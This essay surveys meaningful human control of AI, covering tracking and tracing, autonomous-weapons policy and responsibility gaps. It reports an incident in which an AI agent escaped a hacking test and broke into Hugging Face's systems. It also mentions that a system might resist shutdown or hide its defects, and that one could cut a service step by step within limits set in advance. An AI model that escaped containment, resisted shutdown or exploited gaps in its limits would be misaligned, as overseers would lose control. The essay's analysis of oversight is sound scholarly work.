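People usually have several reasons at once, and these can conflict. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio therefore arranged reasons on a "proximity scale". A driver may steer right because she wants to leave the motorway, because she wants to go home, and because she wants to sleep well and do her job properly tomorrow. Veluwenkamp explains that the more immediate reasons tend to be simpler and closer in time to the action. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, adds that the distant reasons explain why a system follows a strategy, and the immediate ones explain how it carries out that strategy. Society's values and norms are at the distant end.

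Mecacci and Santoni de Sio applied the scale to dual-mode cars, which can drive themselves or be driven by a person. In 2016 a driver died when his Tesla, steering itself, failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road. The car did respond to his immediate reasons, and would have slowed down if he had braked. But he also wanted to arrive alive, and the car responded poorly to that. It didn't detect the lorry, or that he was unready to take over, which would have been a good reason to slow down and stop at the roadside. A more capable car might have detected both, so more automation can sometimes mean more human control.

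A designer could tell the car to act on the driver's most immediate reason unless it conflicts with a more distant one. Suppose a tired driver comes across a wreck and wants to drive on home, in a country where the law requires him to stop and help. Under this rule the car would pull over against his wishes. It would still be under human control, because the law expresses human reasons too, but no longer under the driver's. Designers could also choose a rule that gave drivers more freedom. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio leave that choice to policy.

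*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) applies the distinction to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks. An agent can follow the immediate reasons perfectly but fail to track the distant ones, as the health authority's system would if it cut average waiting times by neglecting remote villages.

### Reasons people have and reasons they think they have

Veluwenkamp found a deeper ambiguity in the word "reasons". A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, usually a belief together with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. If Alida takes an umbrella to work because she wrongly thinks it will rain, she has a motivating reason to take it but no normative one.

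Earlier accounts of meaningful human control mostly required systems to follow people's intentions and plans. Veluwenkamp thinks this is a mistake. A drug addict acts on motivating reasons, since he craves the drug and believes that taking it will satisfy the craving, but he lacks control because he can't respond to the normative reasons for stopping, which are the facts that count in favour of it. If the theory of guidance control is about normative reasons, an account of meaningful human control built on it should be too.

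The difference grows with the system's ability. Suppose the board wants to close a clinic because incorrect attendance figures have led it to believe that hardly anyone goes there. A system that tracked the board's motivating reasons would close the clinic, while one that tracked normative reasons would keep it open, and could be right to do so even if nobody on the board agreed. The normative reading allows a very capable system to track the relevant reasons better than the people it serves, but it also makes it harder to see how those people are still in control.

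Some supporters of the account claim that tracking can help identify who is responsible. Veluwenkamp thinks it can't if all normative reasons are agent-neutral, meaning that they apply to everyone alike. If I should visit my mother because she is my mother, that reason is particular to me, but if I should visit her because it would produce happiness, anyone who could produce as much happiness has a similar reason. Classical utilitarians think all moral reasons are agent-neutral. If they are right, the board, the developer and the minister have the same moral reasons, and nobody can find the responsible person by asking whose reasons the system tracked.

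Supporters of the account could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, but they would then have to reject many versions of a popular moral theory. They could return to motivating reasons, which always belong to somebody, but the theory of guidance control would then no longer support their account. Veluwenkamp prefers to use tracking only to specify how the system should behave, and tracing alone to determine who is responsible. This seems the cleanest solution, but it makes the whole account of responsibility depend on somebody understanding the system.

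### Making the conditions usable

Engineers need to know more about what "responsiveness to the relevant moral reasons" involves before they can build it. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2022) proposes four properties to design for. Its examples include a company that uses AI to score job applicants' video interviews.

One property is an explicit "moral operational design domain". Engineers already specify the conditions in which a system can work. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want them to also specify the conditions in which it ought to work. People can injure someone with a hammer, for example, but they ought to use it on nails. In hiring, this might mean stating that the system must reduce discrimination and leave applicants some say in how they present themselves.

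The people and the AI should also have compatible representations of the task and of each other. A car becomes dangerous if it operates as if the driver were in control while the driver thinks the car is. In hiring, the employer and the applicants may mean different things by "creativity", and the system may measure something different from both.

People should be responsible only for what they have the authority to control, and should have authority only over what they are able to control. A manager who merely signs off on the system's list of recommended applicants has the authority to reject the list but may have lost the ability to judge it.

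Finally, the system's actions should be explicitly linked to the decisions of people who know they are responsible. People should be aware of their responsibility when they make a decision with moral implications, and investigators should be able to readily trace any outcome back to the human decisions that led to it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues concede that this may demand more than the original tracing condition did. They consider all four properties necessary but not sufficient. Each is a matter of degree, and how much of each is enough remains an open question.

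Other researchers have tried to measure control, mostly in cars. Calvert describes a "cascade" model that estimates how far each person connected with an automated vehicle can exert meaningful control, and produces a score for tracing. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), another team interviewed 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving features and found that the cars didn't always do what users expected and that users didn't consistently follow the operating rules. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines drivers' reports of how much control they feel with measurements of their behaviour.

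Collecting both kinds of evidence makes sense because people can feel in control when they aren't. The health authority could similarly ask each board member to predict how the budget would change if, say, flu cases doubled in one district, then run the system and compare the results. Wrong predictions would suggest that the board didn't understand the system's capabilities, however confident its members felt.

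### A formula and an opaque system

Suppose first that the health authority uses a simple formula. It weights each district's population, average age, rate of serious illness and ambulance calls from last year, adds them up, and shares out the money according to the totals. The chief planner wrote the formula, and it fits on one page.

The planner can test whether the formula tracks the relevant facts and reasons by asking how its output would change if they were different. If a district's population aged, the district would get more money, as it should. But if the board decided that nobody should wait more than half an hour for an ambulance, the budget would stay the same, because the formula doesn't include waiting times. The formula also uses last year's calls, which, like the snow in the wolf pictures, are a poor stand-in for what matters. In one district, ambulances arrive so late that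 families have started driving patients to hospital themselves, so calls have fallen and the formula gives the district less money.

The formula therefore tracks badly, but the planner can find both faults by reading the page and then correct them. If she also accepts that people may hold her responsible for the results, the tracing condition is met. A simple formula doesn't guarantee this. She may know that the number of calls is misleading but regard the budget as the board's responsibility, while the board accepts responsibility but believes the formula measures need. The tracing condition would then fail, as it did with the programmers and the commanders.

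Now suppose the authority uses an AI system whose reasoning no official can follow. The system infers from hospital records, traffic data and thousands of complaint letters that families are driving patients to hospital, and it gives the district more ambulances. When the board adds a limit on waiting times, the system adjusts the budget sensibly. Its forecasts are better than the planners', and it takes account of considerations they would have missed.

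Officials can test some of this without following the reasoning. They can change the board's priorities and see whether the money moves in the right direction. They can also swap the names of two districts, which should not change the allocations. These tests directly check the "what if" claims that tracking depends on.

Tracing is harder. *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) notes that even the designers of many AI systems have trouble fully understanding them. The authority could record every human decision, including the choice of training data, the wording of the purpose and the final vote. But if a district ended up with too few ambulances, the record might not show which decision had caused the shortage.

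### When tracking succeeds and tracing fails

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that a system that responds to reasons, but that nobody understands and endorses, isn't under meaningful human control, however intelligent it is. They compare its actions to those of a person under psychological manipulation, which respond to somebody's reasons but not to that person's own. So on their account, a system isn't under meaningful human control just because it tracks human reasons better than any official does.

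How much somebody has to understand remains unclear. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), which adapts the two conditions to scientific research, holds that tracing fails if people can't understand how the behaviour unfolds. By this strict standard, nobody controls the opaque budgeting system. The standard makes sense in science, where researchers usually want to know why a result holds as well as whether it does.

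The original tracing condition is less strict. It requires an understanding of what the system can do and what its use may cause, and doesn't mention how the system works. Anaesthetists have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s without a complete theory of how they work. They know the doses, the side effects and which patients are most at risk, and they take responsibility for their patients. A planner could know the budgeting system in a similar way. She might know that it forecasts well in ordinary winters and badly in epidemics, that it tends to underestimate need where records are poor, and who would suffer if it got the budget wrong.

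The comparison works less well for a system that can take a wide range of actions. An anaesthetic does roughly the same thing each time, and doctors have used it on millions of patients. The budgeting system may propose a kind of plan that nobody has seen before, such as closing three hospitals and paying for better roads. The planner could predict little about the effects of such a plan from her experience with earlier budgets.

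Perhaps several people could share the understanding, with a statistician knowing the forecasts, a doctor the treatments and an engineer the software. The account already allows people to rely on one another, as the pilot relies on his mechanics. But one person must still understand enough of what the others know to see what the system may do, and must accept responsibility for it, because otherwise everyone could reasonably assume that the dangerous part was someone else's job.

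The board might also argue that its responsibility traces back to its decision to adopt the system. It knew it was choosing something it didn't understand, just as someone who tosses a coin knows the result will be random. This would make the board responsible for adopting the system. But someone who tosses a coin knows both possible results and the chance of each. If the board knows only that the system has usually been right, it knows much less about its gamble.

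Poor understanding also weakens the case that the system tracks reasons at all, since tracking has to be demonstrable and verifiable. Suppose the system recommends closing an emergency department that every official would keep. It may have noticed something they all missed, or it may have relied on an irrelevant feature, like the snowy background. Officials can most easily verify the system's judgement in cases they can judge themselves. They can also vary the inputs and compare forecasts with later results, but they can only vary what they have thought of, and the results may come too late. It is therefore hardest to establish that the system tracks human reasons better than any official in cases that officials cannot judge themselves, where this would matter most.

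Supporters of delegation could respond by weakening the tracing condition until a good record of results was enough. This would be an argument for accepting less control in return for better results, and it wouldn't show that people still had as much control as before. The argument has some merit. Abbink and colleagues point out that people shouldn't overrate human control, since less of it sometimes means more safety. A self-driving car, for example, never gets drunk. Similarly, if the opaque system's budget would save more lives than the formula's, insisting on a system that officials understand could lead to more deaths.

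The account only defines when people have meaningful control, so it supports a prohibition only if we add that certain decisions require such control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want to protect human control wherever basic rights such as life and physical integrity are at stake, which would plausibly include decisions about a health budget.

With that addition, the account permits delegation to a system whose reasoning nobody can follow, as long as at least one person understands what it can do, where it fails and the possible effects of its use, and accepts responsibility for it. It rules out delegation when nobody can understand these things. Allowing the first kind of delegation doesn't require weakening the tracing condition, and weakening it to allow the second would defeat its purpose. Even the permitted kind leaves the board less answerable than it would be with the formula.

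Greater capability doesn't always make tracing harder. If the system only becomes more accurate at dividing a fixed sum among the same services, the planner has no more possible effects to understand. If it also becomes able to negotiate contracts, reorganise hospitals and write its own instructions to staff, she has many more. The authority could therefore keep the tracing condition achievable, even with a very capable system, by restricting what the system may do.

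## A human decision each time, or limits set in advance

If the health authority restricts what its AI system may do, it makes its most important decisions before the system runs. Some people think this is too early for grave matters, such as killing someone in war or closing a town's only emergency department, and want a person to judge each case as it comes up. Others think people can keep control through prior limits, which are bounds they set on task, place, time and permitted action before a system runs. Both sides look for control in particular human decisions but disagree about when people must make them.

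Most of the argument has been about autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them.

### The case for judging each attack

Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to watch a road that enemy fighters use. Its software classifies a man with a long tube on his shoulder as a fighter carrying a rocket launcher. A person looking at the video might see that the tube is a rolled-up carpet. Or the man might be a fighter who has just put the launcher down and raised his hands. The commander couldn't have settled either question at take-off, because the man wasn't on the road yet.

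The laws of war require judgements of this kind. Armed forces must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. Whether a strike would do disproportionate harm depends on who is nearby and how much the strike would achieve at that moment. But Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person operating an autonomous weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. The operator can at best predict that the attack will be lawful.

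Article 36 and Roff and Moyes therefore want an informed person to start each attack. Human Rights Watch similarly demands that humans control "individual attacks, not simply overall operations", as quoted by Nathan Wood (2026), who argues against this view in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*. Wood also counts Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini among those who think nobody may use such weapons without meaningful human control, though he notes that they have explored how its requirements vary with context.

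Judging each case also makes somebody answerable for it. An officer who approved the strike can explain why she thought the man was a fighter, but one who only chose the patrol's road and hours can't, because she never considered him. Some supporters think this matters even if the machine makes no mistakes, because a person's death is serious enough that someone should have thought about it.

On this view, the health authority might let the system divide most of the money, but the board would have to consider each hospital closure separately, with the evidence and enough time to read it. European data-protection law similarly gives individuals a qualified right to avoid decisions based solely on automated processing. The EU's highest court applied this right to credit scores in its SCHUFA judgment.

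### Wood's case for limits set in advance

Wood thinks that the demand for human control over individual attacks is in effect a ban on autonomous weapons. If a person must approve each attack, a weapon that attacks without approval is unacceptable by definition, however carefully its users have restricted it. Human Rights Watch says openly that only a ban can guarantee meaningful control. But Wood points out that the same standard would forbid anti-missile systems that armed forces have used for decades, which often have to fire before a person could decide. It might also forbid munitions that scatter several warheads, since the person who fires them can't foresee the conditions in which each one will land.

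Supporters of the strict view could make an exception for defence against missiles, where the target isn't a person. That would cover the most obvious cases, but they would also be conceding that people can sometimes control a weapon without approving each shot.

Wood's own account starts from the many ways people can restrict a weapon before they release it. Some restrictions are physical. A drone with a range of five miles won't attack a city fifty miles away, and one that carries a single grenade can't bring down a tall building. People can also program a drone to switch off after an hour.

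Other restrictions depend on knowing the weapon's weaknesses. Wood describes an anti-tank weapon that finds its targets by radar, sound and vibrations in the ground. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or use it at night, when farmers are asleep but enemy tanks may still be out. She can also make it hold fire unless several sensors indicate a tank, or give it a list of markings and forbid it to attack anything with those markings. On soft ground, where tanks cause little vibration, she may need to turn off the vibration sensor, or the weapon will never fire.

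If she then sends the weapon to destroy every armoured vehicle in one square of the map, Wood thinks each vehicle it hits is a target because she chose it. He borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh between the "policy loop", where people write the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", where the weapon carries them out. People need to be in the policy loop. If the weapon hits a bulldozer after all, the commander still had control, because she knew of the risk and accepted it, like a soldier who throws a grenade into a building that may have civilians inside.

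This puts Wood at odds with Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who require a system to track the relevant moral reasons. His counterexample is an office thermostat. Suppose a colleague with a medical condition is coming to a meeting and will fall ill if the room is cold. The thermostat can't respond to that reason, but it would be odd to say that its owner has lost control of it when he has just forgotten to turn it up. Wood concludes that people can control a machine negligently or even criminally, and that responding to moral reasons is up to them, not the machine.

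The thermostat example is persuasive partly because the owner knows almost everything a thermostat can do. Wood accepts that deployers also have to know a system well enough to reasonably foresee what it will bring about, and to know which restrictions would narrow the possible results. When they do, he calls the system "will-extending", because it carries out what they have decided.

Wood contrasts this with "will-offloading" systems, mainly using the example of software that recommends targets for a person to approve. The person makes every final choice, but may defer to a machine that has processed more information than they have. He thinks people who simply defer aren't meaningfully controlling anything. A commander who plans an attack carefully and then releases an autonomous weapon may therefore have more control than an analyst who approves each strike from a list.

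This objection is strong against relying on approval alone, but weaker against the strict view, which already requires real judgement from whoever approves. It also applies to Wood's proposal. If the commander asks an AI system where and when to send the weapon and with which sensors, she may defer to it on these limits as easily as the analyst defers on targets.

The health authority's board is closer to the analyst, since it reads a summary and votes for the top-ranked budget. On Wood's account, the board might gain control by approving fewer decisions and doing more planning, as long as it understood the system well enough to set effective limits.

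### When nobody can foresee what happens inside the limits

Wood rules out systems that keep learning after their release, and he thinks responsible use requires narrow limits on area and duration. But he also holds that people can control a weapon that is somewhat unpredictable. A soldier controls a grenade even though he can't know where each fragment will go. If a weapon's effects are too unpredictable to confine to lawful targets, Wood would say that using it may break the laws of war, but that this is a different fault from lacking control.

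The grenade is unpredictable only in a limited way, though. The soldier knows roughly how far the fragments will fly and what they do to people. But people may not know what kinds of things an AI system will do.

Suppose the health authority's board lets its system move money between services every month without asking. The system may not take more than 5% of any service's budget in a month, and it may not close an emergency department. The board doesn't know what the system will do in March, but that needn't matter if the board would accept any single transfer of that size. However, the system could take 5% from mental-health care every month. By the end of the year, that service would have lost about 46% of its budget without the system breaking either rule.

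An annual cap would prevent this. The board would then have to anticipate the next gap in its limits, perhaps a series of small cuts to three services that the same patients depend on. Approving each transfer separately might not help much either, because each one looks harmless.

So limits set in advance give people control over an unpredictable system only if they would accept everything the limits allow, alone or in combination, or at least know how likely the unacceptable results are. People can do this for a narrow task. For a broad one, the board would have to anticipate the plans it wanted the system to find because it couldn't think of them itself. Manheim and Homewood had a similar doubt about limits for open-ended systems, and Wood's examples don't remove it because they all concern weapons with a single task.

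Another weakness of limits set in advance is that they may not protect civilians, as a recent attack shows. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) relays a *New York Times* investigation which found that human operators had directed the drone to the petrol station, where its software chose a specific target, apparently some propane tanks. If that is right, the operators had set a very tight limit on where the drone could strike. On Wood's account they probably had control of the drone, even if they couldn't say which object it would hit, and they would be responsible for the attack. But the limit protected nobody at the petrol station. It does help to show who is to blame, but people want more than that from human control.

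### What the control is for

The philosopher Jovana Davidovic (2022), in *What’s Wrong with Wanting a “Human in the Loop”?*, argues that the right form of control depends on why people want it. In her academic work she distinguishes five purposes:

- safety and precision, meaning fewer mistakes and less harm;
- responsibility and accountability, so that it is clear who must answer for a failure;
- morality and dignity, since some people think that a machine wrongs the person it kills even when it has identified them correctly;
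- democratic engagement and consent, so that the people a decision affects can understand it and challenge or refuse it;
- institutional stability, where even the appearance of control may help to keep the public's trust.

Where the person belongs depends on which of these purposes they serve. For safety, they belong wherever tests show that they prevent the most mistakes, which may be far from the final decision. For responsibility, an organisation can choose more freely where to place them, as long as everyone knows who is responsible. On most accounts, dignity requires a person to make the last decision before someone dies. Democratic engagement requires a role for the people affected, who are usually neither the operators nor the developers.

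Safety and dignity can conflict, as in the hypothetical case of an automated system that defends a military base by firing on people who approach through enemy territory, wearing the enemy's uniform and carrying a rocket launcher. In trials, it wrongly fires on one person in a thousand when it works alone, and on three in a thousand when an operator confirms each target, because operators get tired and misread the screen. Somebody who wants human control for the sake of safety should remove the operator, while somebody who wants it for the sake of dignity should keep her and accept that more people will die by mistake.

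Davidovic would remove the operator. She sees no significant moral difference between picking out one target and describing all the targets in an area, if the information is equally good. She cares about which arrangement works better, and doubts there is a moral reason to add an operator who doesn't improve the results.

Her comparison assumes that the information is equally good in both cases. The strict view is most convincing when the information differs, as when the man on the road turns out to be carrying a carpet. If the person who confirms the target can see something that the person who wrote the description couldn't have known, safety is a reason to keep both people involved. But if the system detects more than either of them, the strict view has to rest on dignity or answerability, and its supporters have to say how many extra deaths they would accept to preserve these.

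Davidovic also doubts that operators always have the control they seem to. Developers test a weapon together with its operators. She imagines testers who keep rejecting correct identifications whenever the target is next to something that looks like a school bus but isn't. The developers remove the object from the display, and the testers start to accept the correct identifications. The weapon has become more accurate, but partly because the developers have made it easier for operators to accept its judgement. An operator who then approves a strike may be less responsible for it than her position suggests.

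People don't have to choose one arrangement for every decision. Aegis, a naval defence system that dates from the 1970s, can track and engage more than 100 targets at once. Its commander chooses from four levels of autonomy for different threats, so the ship can respond automatically to one kind of threat and only with a person's approval to another. Similarly, the health authority could let its system make small transfers by itself and reserve closures for the board.

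### How the rules choose

The main American rule on autonomous weapons, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, is compatible with both views. Its 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). Appropriate judgement could mean approving every shot with one weapon and choosing an area with another. Wood quotes the directive as requiring that trained operators can readily understand the system, see its state and follow clear procedures for turning its functions on and off. These requirements concern competence in using the system and don't require the operator to be able to judge a target as well as the system can.

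The directive also requires senior officials to oversee the development, testing and use of such weapons. But the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

The 2023 wording may change. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The update was due by early September, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported.

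The US military had already revised its targeting doctrine in April. According to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the new text says that humans currently initiate actions, but anticipates systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That may be true today, but the doctrine anticipates a shift towards people only monitoring the AI or having no role at all.

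For more than a decade, countries have discussed international rules on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that covers mines and blinding lasers. The convention's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and decisions under the convention require consensus. A group of government experts now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

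The experts now prefer the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Wood suspects that some states found "meaningful human control" too political. He quotes a 2025 draft that requires a weapon's effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use". This requirement is closer to his own view than to Article 36's, because someone can predict a weapon's effects without approving each attack. It would also rule out a weapon if nobody could predict its behaviour within its limits. The people responsible would have to be able to understand an explanation, but the quoted wording doesn't require them to be as capable as the system.

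The Red Cross asks states for a stricter rule, which would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and restrict the rest. Under that rule, Wood's anti-tank weapon could be lawful within tight limits, but the system that defends the base could not, however few mistakes it made. This seems a reasonable compromise for anyone who cares about both safety and dignity, though it would mean losing any lives that a very accurate anti-personnel weapon might have saved.

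The European Union's AI Act doesn't cover military systems. For civilian AI systems it classes as high-risk, Article 14 requires developers to ensure that people can oversee the system effectively while it is in use. As appropriate, the overseers must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough checking.

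Article 14 of the EU AI Act mostly describes a person on the loop. It comes closest to requiring case-by-case decisions for systems that identify people remotely from faces or other bodily features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it. An amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

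The Act does require the two people who confirm a match to have the necessary competence, training and authority, and Article 26 requires the same of anyone an organisation assigns to oversee a high-risk system. But neither provision specifies how competent an overseer must be compared with the system. An official could meet the requirements and still make things worse by overruling a forecast better than her own.

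The health authority's budgeting system may not be subject to any of these duties. The Act's list includes systems that assess whether individuals qualify for public health services and systems that dispatch ambulances. Deciding how many ambulances each district can afford doesn't clearly fall under either category, although it could affect far more patients.

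## The objection that delegation leaves no one responsible

A law can require an organisation to appoint an overseer, but it can't ensure that the overseer will deserve blame if the system does harm. Some philosophers think that if the system is sufficiently autonomous, nobody will deserve blame. They call this a responsibility gap, where someone ought to be responsible for the harm but no one meets the conditions for responsibility.

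The term comes from Matthias, who in *The responsibility gap* (2004) discussed machines that learn. Robert Sparrow, in *Killer Robots* (2007), applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons (Article 36 later used the same title). Put together, their argument runs like this:

1. When people make or delegate a decision that may kill or gravely harm someone, somebody must be responsible for the outcome.
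2. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they knew enough about what would happen and had enough control over it.
3. Nobody who builds or uses a sufficiently autonomous system has that knowledge and control.
4. The system can't be responsible either.
5. So nobody is responsible for some of the grave harms that such systems cause.
6. So people shouldn't delegate grave decisions to such systems.

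Matthias argued for the objection's premises about knowledge and control, but he thought it unrealistic to give up learning machines and called instead for changes in moral practice and law. Sparrow concluded that such machines should not be used, at least in war.

### Machines that nobody can predict

Matthias thinks that with ordinary machines, the operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator because it describes what the machine will do. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, since nobody expects a candle to explode.

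Machines that learn don't fit this scheme. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to the traffic in the building. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, which costs his company a lot of money. The manufacturer can say that the lift has changed its own settings since it left the factory, and may even have a proof that waiting times will approach the minimum in the long run. But a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so its designers can't remove them all.

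Matthias also doesn't think a human supervisor would always help. He gives the example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas with no experienced pathologist. A pathologist could check every result, but a place that had one wouldn't need the program.

The obvious reply is that people can be responsible for a harm without foreseeing it in detail. The lift's manufacturer couldn't have predicted this executive's missed meeting, but it could have predicted that the lift would sometimes leave people waiting, and added a rule that nobody waits longer than five minutes. If it didn't bother, it was negligent in the ordinary way. In a 2022 paper on responsibility gaps, Peter Königs asks those who believe in them to say more exactly when they occur. The request is fair, because someone who carelessly releases a dangerous machine is clearly still to blame.

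An incident in July 2026 supports Königs. During an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability, an AI agent escaped from its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions, and no human had directed each step. But DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, points out that human choices defined the episode. OpenAI had told the agent to pursue advanced attacks, made it less likely to refuse them, and relied on containment that failed. It would be odd to say that nobody was responsible just because nobody chose every action.

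But negligence only covers cases in which somebody was careless. If everyone took reasonable precautions and the system still killed someone, people who deny that there is a responsibility gap have to call the death an accident. Such cases will probably become more common as systems improve. Once the health authority's system has forecast better than the planners for ten years, a careful board would normally follow its advice, and might be negligent if it didn't. On the rare occasion when the advice is disastrous, the board will therefore have a strong defence against a charge of negligence.

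### The bombing of surrendering soldiers

Sparrow imagines an aircraft controlled by an AI system that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The system has not malfunctioned or received confused orders. It has a reason for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would be charged with war crimes, and Sparrow asks who should be tried when an AI system does it.

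Sparrow starts with the programmers. They may be to blame if they were negligent, but if they warned the armed forces that the system could attack the wrong people, whoever deployed it accepted that risk. He also thinks that a system's autonomy breaks the link between its programmers and its choices, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. This comparison somewhat understates the programmers' responsibility, because they have more control than parents do over what they create and can test it before releasing it.

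The commander who sent the aircraft is the more natural person to hold responsible. An officer who orders an artillery barrage is responsible for the shells that go astray, and Sparrow accepts the same for existing autonomous weapons. He thinks holding the commander responsible becomes unfair when the weapon really chooses its own targets, because she would be blamed for choices she didn't control. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich argues against Sparrow that commanders do control whether such weapons inflict harm, and that superiors can be responsible because they are in command.

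Military law already treats commanders of human soldiers similarly. Soldiers also make their own choices, but a commander can be guilty if she knew or should have known that they were committing crimes and did nothing to stop them. The same principle could apply to a commander who had evidence that the aircraft might bomb surrendering soldiers.

Command responsibility narrows the gap in responsibility but does not always close it. When human soldiers murder prisoners, their commander's guilt adds to theirs, but if a robot kills the prisoners, she is the only guilty party. A court could convict her of the murders, which seems too harsh if she only supervised the weapon badly. If it convicted her only of bad supervision, nobody would be guilty of the murders.

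Sparrow faces the difficulty of explaining what kind of choosing relieves the commander of responsibility. He admits that unpredictability isn't enough, because artillery is unpredictable too. He compares the weapon to a child soldier, who has enough autonomy to escape an adult's control but too little to be fully responsible. The comparison may weaken his case, because most people would blame a warlord for what his child soldiers do, and more severely than if he had sent adults. In a later paper, *Robots and respect*, Sparrow argues that autonomous weapons fail to respect the enemy's humanity, and acknowledges that the strongest form of this argument depends on thinking of the robot itself as doing the killing. Someone who thinks the commander kills by means of the robot has much less reason to believe in a responsibility gap.

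The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow thinks that a machine can be responsible only if it is a suitable object of punishment, and that punishment requires the ability to suffer. Docking a robot's wages or cutting off its internet access wouldn't count as punishment unless we would owe the robot something if we found out it was innocent. A machine that could suffer in this way would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a human would still put a person at risk.

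Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), takes a broader view of what it means to hold something responsible. People respond to wrongdoing in many ways, and they can direct some of these responses, such as correcting bad behaviour, at a machine that feels nothing. This makes it easier to find something to hold responsible, but retraining the aircraft may not do much to console a dead soldier's family.

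Correcting the machine afterwards also can't deter it the way the prospect of a trial deters a pilot. DeBardeleben considers whether developers could give AI systems something to lose, but is wary of the idea. A system with a strong interest in its own survival might resist being shut down or hide its defects.

### Taking responsibility without being at fault

Other philosophers accept that nobody may be to blame and suggest that someone could take responsibility anyway. Maximilian Kiener argued in 2022 that people may be able to do this at will, much as they can make something permissible by consenting to it. He denies that a commander can sign up in advance for blame and punishment, but he thinks she can make herself answerable for what the machine did, even after the harm.

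This has some appeal, since victims often want somebody to face them as much as they want somebody to suffer. But if nobody volunteers, the gap remains unless someone has a duty to come forward. And although a commander who takes responsibility for the bombing can apologise, pay compensation and order an inquiry, she can't give her own reasons for killing the soldiers, because she had none.

Trystan Goetze (2022) bases such a duty on the connection between computing professionals and the systems they build. When a small child breaks a neighbour's window, the parents apologise and pay for the glass even if they were watching him properly. Goetze thinks developers are similarly entangled with their systems and should take vicarious responsibility for them. This is plausible for a team of five who spent years on one program, but less so for a large model built by thousands of employees and contractors,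 most of whom never made a decision that affected the case. The company could take responsibility for all of them, but its apology would be rather different from a parent's.

### Whether every gap is bad

Perhaps people should accept that sometimes nobody is responsible. Matthias himself describes a technician steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody blames the technician, and society bears the loss.

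*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) discusses a more developed version of this reply, by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller. People accept that bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone involved took reasonable care. Simpson and Müller would accept the same of AI systems if using them reduces the total risk, minimises the risk to each person, and keeps failures as rare as is technologically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable, but they object that this restates the problem. Engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but lawyers are still arguing about what it means for AI.

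Sparrow objects to weapons that typically make it impossible to find anyone responsible, though he accepts that accidents happen in war. He thinks the least we owe our enemies is that someone should accept responsibility for their deaths, and that to do otherwise is to treat them like vermin. He also thinks their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what that person's reasons were. Königs isn't convinced that responsibility gaps would violate the principles of just war or have the bad consequences people fear.

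This disagreement matters most when the machine is better than the people it replaces. Sparrow's argument would rule out an autonomous weapon that killed a tenth as many civilians as human soldiers do, if nobody was responsible for those deaths. One can share his view of what we owe the dead and still doubt that having someone responsible justifies ten deaths instead of one.

John Danaher goes further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), arguing that some responsibility gaps are welcome. In a tragic choice, something of great value will be lost whatever a person does. A doctor with two dying patients and one ventilator has to let one of them die, and may feel guilty for years although she did nothing wrong. Asking a colleague to choose would pass the burden to him, but if she delegates the choice to a machine, nobody has to carry it.

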